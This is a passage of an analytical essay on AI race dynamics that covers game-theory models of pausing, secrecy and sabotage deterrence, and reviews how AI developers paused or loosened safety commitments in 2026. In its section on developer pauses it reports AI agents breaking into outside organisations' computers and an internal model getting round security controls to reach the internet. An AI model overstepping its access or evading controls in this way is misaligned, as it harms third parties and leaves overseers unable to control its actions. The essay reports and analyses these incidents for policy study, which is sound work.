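| Shared cost | Its own choice | If the rival keeps a normal pace | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Normal pace | 60 | 30 |
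| 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Normal pace | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

If the rival accelerates, both countries bear the shared loss whatever the other country does, so the loss cancels out (Tan's cancellation) and that country does 20 better by accelerating too. If the rival keeps a normal pace, a country that accelerates gains 20 but brings the shared loss on both, so it is better off accelerating only if that loss is below 20. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the shared loss is 10 and a stag hunt when it is 30.

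The last column depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if it did. If each accelerating country added a danger of 30, for example, a country would do better to keep a normal pace even when its rival accelerated, because accelerating too would gain it 20 but add 30 to its loss.

They also consider countries that choose again each round until AGI arrives. The threat that a rival will accelerate later can then keep countries at a normal pace, provided that slow development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

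Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would pause work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about whether the technology will work. Their formulas then give these results:

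| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with how good a safe victory is | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect |

Unequal states may act differently. If one state would have an 88% chance of winning when both race, it pauses while the weaker one races in the range from about 1.4 to 3.6 times. The weaker state has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners.

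A state that "pauses" in this model can still win the race. When two states are evenly matched and one pauses, it wins 18% of the time, and those wins are safe, so its pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12% even though the other state races. A state that stopped work completely would have no chance of winning, so stopping would not lower the risk, which matches Tan's result. The top range in the table is therefore better evidence for careful development than for a true moratorium.

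*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, studies how competition to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. According to Fudenberg and Koh, each developer in the paper's model decides once and for all, as in the 2016 model. This assumption suits a choice that is hard to reverse. But a developer that can't change course can't reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste, and those responses sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

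### Hidden progress

A firm may have a much more capable system inside its laboratory than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting each firm see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an understanding to limit their speed can then race unseen until it deploys the first system it developed by racing. By the time its rival reacts, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close while both race at full speed.

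How long a delay pacing can survive depends on the danger. The following limits come from applying their formula to the earlier example, with a hazard that stays constant once capability has passed the edge of safety and a period of 20 years:

| Effective hazard | Longest delay at which firms can still pace |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.55 | 10 months |
| 0.6 | 21 months |
| 0.9 | 12 years |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

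Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is just great enough to make pacing worthwhile. All these limits would be a tenth as long if every rate in the example were ten times higher, as might be the case in a fast-moving industry. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

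In this version of the model, a system creates no danger until its owner deploys it. A developer could also lose control of a system while testing it. Restraint would then matter before deployment, but a rival could not tell whether the developer was showing any.

Greater openness doesn't help in every model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams may take less care when they know one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead risks losing its lead if it slows down. Tan expects openness to calm a race while AGI is still far away, but thinks that near the end a country may rush out an unsafe system if it sees its rival about to succeed.

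These results are compatible. Information about a rival's conduct supports restraint if there is still time to respond and a response would hurt the rival. If the next system will decide the race, the trailing side mainly learns from the same information that it has nothing to lose by cutting corners.

### How long could a pause last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a race between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so if the leader stops, the follower slows down and needs 12 months to catch up. A country that pauses continues its safety research, which makes later systems less dangerous.

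| What the countries do | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

The leader gets nearly all the benefit of the first year of a pause without the follower's help. To pause for longer, it needs an agreement, because otherwise the follower would overtake it.

The table takes its starting level of danger from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a single country developing at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe. It also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other's project. The benefit of a long pause depends heavily on this assumption. If the follower completes its own project regardless, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79% instead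 of 7%.

Gan then asks whether two countries would keep such an agreement. In his example, each gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, and 1.0 if both race. A country caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 32%. A cheater would still succeed 68% of the time, but a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 are together worth 2.5, the same as pausing.

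A country must catch a cheating rival before the rival takes the lead, and it has less time to do so the longer a pause lasts. Both countries keep adding computer chips, so a secret project started later would progress faster. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. Inspections must therefore become more intensive, and eventually their burden outweighs the agreement's benefits.

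| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which both countries would keep it |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both also commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | They would never agree |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, much longer than any of these. Gan's figures are illustrative, and he says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. But the response time shrinks regardless of those values, because computing power keeps growing while capability stands still. An agreement that also limited chips would make it shrink more slowly.

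### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A country that can't persuade its rival to slow down might force it to. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that saw a rival close to a decisive advantage could spy on its project, corrupt its software, attack the power supply of its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. They expect that no state would seek dominance if it knew its rivals could respond this way.

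The threat works differently from mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name. Suppose a project costs country A 20 and would bring it 100 if it succeeded, but its success would leave country B 100 worse off. Sabotaging the project costs B 10.

B would lose 10 by sabotaging A's project, compared with 100 by retaliating with nuclear weapons, so the threat of sabotage is easier to believe. But sabotage does A less harm, because A loses only the 20 it has invested. A will go ahead if it has more than a 20% chance of escaping sabotage, so B must be able to stop the project more than 80% of the time to deter A. In the earlier nuclear example, a 5% chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack.

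The first difficulty is detection, because B can't sabotage what it doesn't see. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states watching one another's chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in software, or wrongly suspect one. Supporters of the proposal answer that the most advanced projects need enormous data centres and large staffs, which are hard to hide from spies. This is a good answer while advanced AI needs so much hardware, but it would be weaker if better methods let a small, dispersed project reach the same goal.

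B must also consider what A will do next. If sabotage carries a 5% chance of starting a war in which B would lose 1,000, B's expected loss from sabotage rises from 10 to 60, and B would still do better to act. At 10%, the expected loss is 110, and B would rather let A succeed. A therefore has reason to present any attack on its data centres as an act of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the dangers of an AI race, especially if a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. That inability is Fearon's commitment problem, with AGI as the source of the later advantage.

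Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states limit escalation by agreeing in advance on a ladder of responses that begins with covert cyberattacks, and by building data centres far from cities. Remote data centres would mean fewer deaths in a strike, but would also make a strike easier to contemplate.

It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. A data centre that trains a commercial system looks much like one that trains a weapon. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI that does AI research without human help, since it could improve very quickly. But developers may hand this work over to AI gradually, with no single step that clearly warrants sabotage. In the climate experiments, groups that didn't know where the danger began kept taking small risks until they suffered the loss. A rival that expected developers to do the same might sabotage them early, while it still could.

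Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage already exists, because powerful states can attack one another's data centres whether or not anyone recommends it. In a later essay, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence as the best available option. If they are right that states will be tempted to sabotage one another's projects, it makes sense to agree on limits beforehand. But that temptation doesn't by itself create a stable balance, because a state that fears sabotage can hide its project, spread it over many sites or hurry to finish, and each of these makes the threat less reliable.

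## Have competing AI developers restrained one another so far?

The leading AI developers slowed parts of their work several times in 2026, usually after their own systems had broken into other people's computers. There is little sign that any of them did so because a rival had slowed down. The clearest case of one developer following another came on 12 September 2026, when OpenAI promised to let outside safety evaluators work inside the company, hours after Anthropic had made the same promise.

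A developer can restrain itself, match a rival's restraint, try to restrain a rival, or loosen its own rules because of a rival. A company that can't control the model it is training has reason to stop even if it has no competitors, so when several companies slow down around the same time, it is easy to mistake self-restraint for matching.

### Rules that weaken when a rival is careless

In its first safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In October 2024 it added an exception allowing it to lower its own requirements if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. A similar clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer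 releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

This is the reasoning of Conitzer's tenant, who can safely light a candle once his neighbour has lit one. Whether it holds for AI depends on the danger. If one unprotected model already helps terrorists make a biological weapon, a second may add little risk, because they need only one. But if any powerful system might escape its developer's control, a second careless developer adds another chance of disaster.

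Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It will now delay a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to the policy quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Tan's "saviour premium" describes the same motive. American developers are usually only months apart, so the new condition leaves few occasions for a pause.

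A few days later, a dispute with the US Defense Department showed why a developer might doubt that restraint does any good. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, so the department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The same day, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for secret government work. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's worries about safety, but critics cited by Axios think the agreement gives the military a great deal of freedom. Anthropic did gain something from refusing, because Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

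### Putting pressure on rivals

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude avoided false answers partly by refusing to answer, up to 70% of the time in one test. Such tests can expose faults that a company has missed or kept quiet about. But customers could already use every model tested, so these tests came too late to stop a dangerous release.

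Public criticism may have had some effect on xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called this irresponsible and reckless, and xAI published a report on 20 August. By then xAI had also agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, so its rivals' criticism may not be why it published the report.

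Developers have also asked governments to restrain all developers. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then became a major donor to a political group that opposes state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to one that favours regulation.

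By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding federal rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes politicians as slow to respond to AI. According to Business Standard, he argued that voluntary commitments no longer covered some of the risks, so governments needed mandatory tests and the power to restrict dangerous systems. Scientific American reports that Anthropic also planned to bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, the day Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

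*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories did not ask their own companies to slow down, and the statement describes each company as under intense pressure not to do so alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The appeal is better evidence of fear than of restraint, but staff at each company could see from it that their counterparts elsewhere were afraid too. In a stag hunt, knowing this makes it easier to hold back.

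### What the developers paused

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Several pauses followed at OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Announced in 2026 | What the developer stopped | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks | Release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
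| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training exercises, for several weeks | Release of Claude Fable 5.1 the next day |
| OpenAI, late September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, then the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety and security work |
| Anthropic, 30 November | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | Sales of current models and smaller-scale research |

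OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

The first three pauses each followed trouble at the company that paused. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude hacked three organisations. OpenAI paused in September after an internal model got round security controls and reached the internet, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Meta had a similar incident in August, and Google admitted in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Since all four companies had trouble of their own, a slowdown at any of them is weak evidence that it was following the others.

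OpenAI's rivals continued to announce and release models while it paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, after OpenAI's second pause had become public. In November, Anthropic released new versions of its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they intend to moderate the pace of development, not stop it.

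### The promises of September

Amodei wrote in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists Amodei's three proposals: outside evaluators inside each company, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and cooperation with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

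Anthropic immediately committed to giving the evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and promised to do the same. OpenAI was matching its rival's openness rather than its speed. This could still make a slowdown easier later, because an evaluator inside a company may notice if the company is secretly racing, the problem Fudenberg and Koh studied.

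Musk and Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, also praised Amodei's essay that day. Before it appeared, Altman had told employees on 11 September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). In an interview the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

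Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests another motive. Congressional elections were 51 days away, some legislators wanted to act on AI before then, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. The companies might avoid a crackdown on terms set by others if they slowed down voluntarily.

President Donald Trump did not want a slowdown. He had rejected new rules by mid-September, and on September 29th he vowed never to "stifle" AI. That day he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

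Meta and Nvidia could sign it even though neither favoured slowing the whole industry. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that a general slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He would be right if every company took enough care by itself, but a company deciding alone has little reason to consider the harm an accident would do to its rivals and the public.

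Nvidia sells chips to many of the competing developers, so it would lose business if they trained fewer models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that developing AI in the open was safer than leaving it to a few companies.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying the company needed time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and to improve its alignment with human intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

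According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The delay will last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay does not affect models already on sale, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

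Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies. If all work at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, the company would lose nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese rival. For a delay this short, American competitors are the bigger worry, and a law that bound all of them would remove much of that worry. In practice, Anthropic should lose less than six weeks because smaller experiments continue.

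One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to refine them next. Outsiders can't yet tell. Another reader replied that an insider might expose such a public claim if it were false. Moving senior engineers to other work would also be an expensive way to keep up a pretence.

The delay is small relative to how fast Anthropic is developing AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the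 earlier rate.

Amodei also wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human help. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research to make later models more capable. But he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The legal wait would be four to six times as long as the voluntary one, which gives a rough idea of how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone.

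Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. It proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI released its own perplexity figures over time, despite their value to competitors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The essay announces no new pause and doesn't explain who would punish a developer that broke the limits.

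OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, because the claim supports its argument that shared standards should protect careful companies. But the claim is plausible, since OpenAI gave up a planned release while Anthropic and Google released new models.

### Did anyone slow down because a rival had?

Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for an example of such restraint. OpenAI had paused two months earlier, so losing time put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage. Roger Dearnaley, another reader who commented on Amodei's announcement, noted that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about as much. But Amodei did not give OpenAI's pause as a reason for the delay, and Anthropic released new models in the meantime.

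OpenAI's essay suggests why developers rarely match one another's restraint. The company says it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and a developer can't reliably match restraint it can't see. Even when a company announces a pause, its rivals don't know how much research continues inside it.

Fear of a shared disaster probably contributed to the August and September pauses, but it can't explain their timing by itself. Altman was already calling for international oversight of advanced AI in 2023, while OpenAI kept developing more capable systems. In 2026, the companies' own models began breaking into real computers. A company could reduce that danger by stopping its own out-of-control model, whatever its rivals did. It also had a reputation to protect and legal liability to limit, so we can't tell from the pauses how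 much it cared about the loss to everyone.

Expected regulation probably influenced the November announcements. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress that month and were due to take control in January, when Anthropic's delay might end. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a federal AI bill to require audits of recursive self-improvement. A company that has already slowed down can more easily persuade legislators to copy its rules.

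Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and one day's movement in a newly listed share is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. They may have expected six weeks to make little difference to profits.

Employees had more visible influence. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The industry leaders agreed on slowing down after his warning, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Companies depend on a small number of people with rare skills, some of whom expect to suffer in any disaster but gain little from the profits.

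### Is this an attempt to keep out competitors?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it was using public fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. By August 2026 he was comparing its plans to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He expected government tests to hold up new models while China moved ahead. When the companies endorsed a slowdown in September, he dared them to begin without waiting for the government.

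Some on the left share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) adds that a pause is convenient for a company whose existing products would keep earning billions.

Amodei replies that Anthropic supports rules that apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies, and that hindering smaller ones "has never been our intent". A critic quoted in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects that Anthropic circulated a draft law covering any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The largest current models use about 100 times as many, and the laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. If the critic's figures are right, the draft would have applied to models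 well behind the frontier.

But a company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to propose parts of Amodei's November plan. It would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one and keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. An industry that writes its own regulations usually asks for the opposite. Anthropic may have adopted this position partly under pressure. After the draft leaked in October, one of Anthropic's chief lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

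Both companies accepted delays in training before any law required them, which also answers part of Sacks's challenge. They may want both safety and to be rid of competitors, as chemical firms may have wanted both safety and lighter regulation. Others think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has written a bill with Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

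### Would a joint pause be legal?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include an agreement to delay new products, even one made with good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous.

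A developer can lawfully pause on its own, and a rival that sees this can independently decide to pause too. Companies may also lobby together for a law, and if Congress imposed a waiting period on all of them, they would not need an agreement with one another. This may be one reason Amodei wants the government to help with coordination.

Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He was right about tests, security and pauses at his own company. His offer to slow down alongside others is harder to carry out, because executives who agreed on dates with one another would be taking a legal risk. But that risk doesn't explain why no other leading developer announced a similar training pause when OpenAI did in September.

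### Talks between the United States and China

Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed down more than that, he argues, unrestrained Chinese projects would pull ahead. He has proposed a series of agreements, starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then shared testing, and finally a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

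The American and Chinese governments have not come close to agreeing on a limit to how fast AI is developed, and neither has announced any limit on training or any system of inspection. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could be useful if an American or Chinese AI agent accidentally attacks the other country's computers, because the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

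Chinese officials also warn about recursive self-improvement in their own AI safety framework. But they rejected Amodei's September essay. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt international cooperation on AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

They had some reason to see it that way, because Amodei also wants to stop exports of advanced chips to China. American policy has wavered. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped, and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 chip. A longer American lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but it would also give China a reason to hurry and to suspect that any slowdown Washington proposed was meant to keep it behind.
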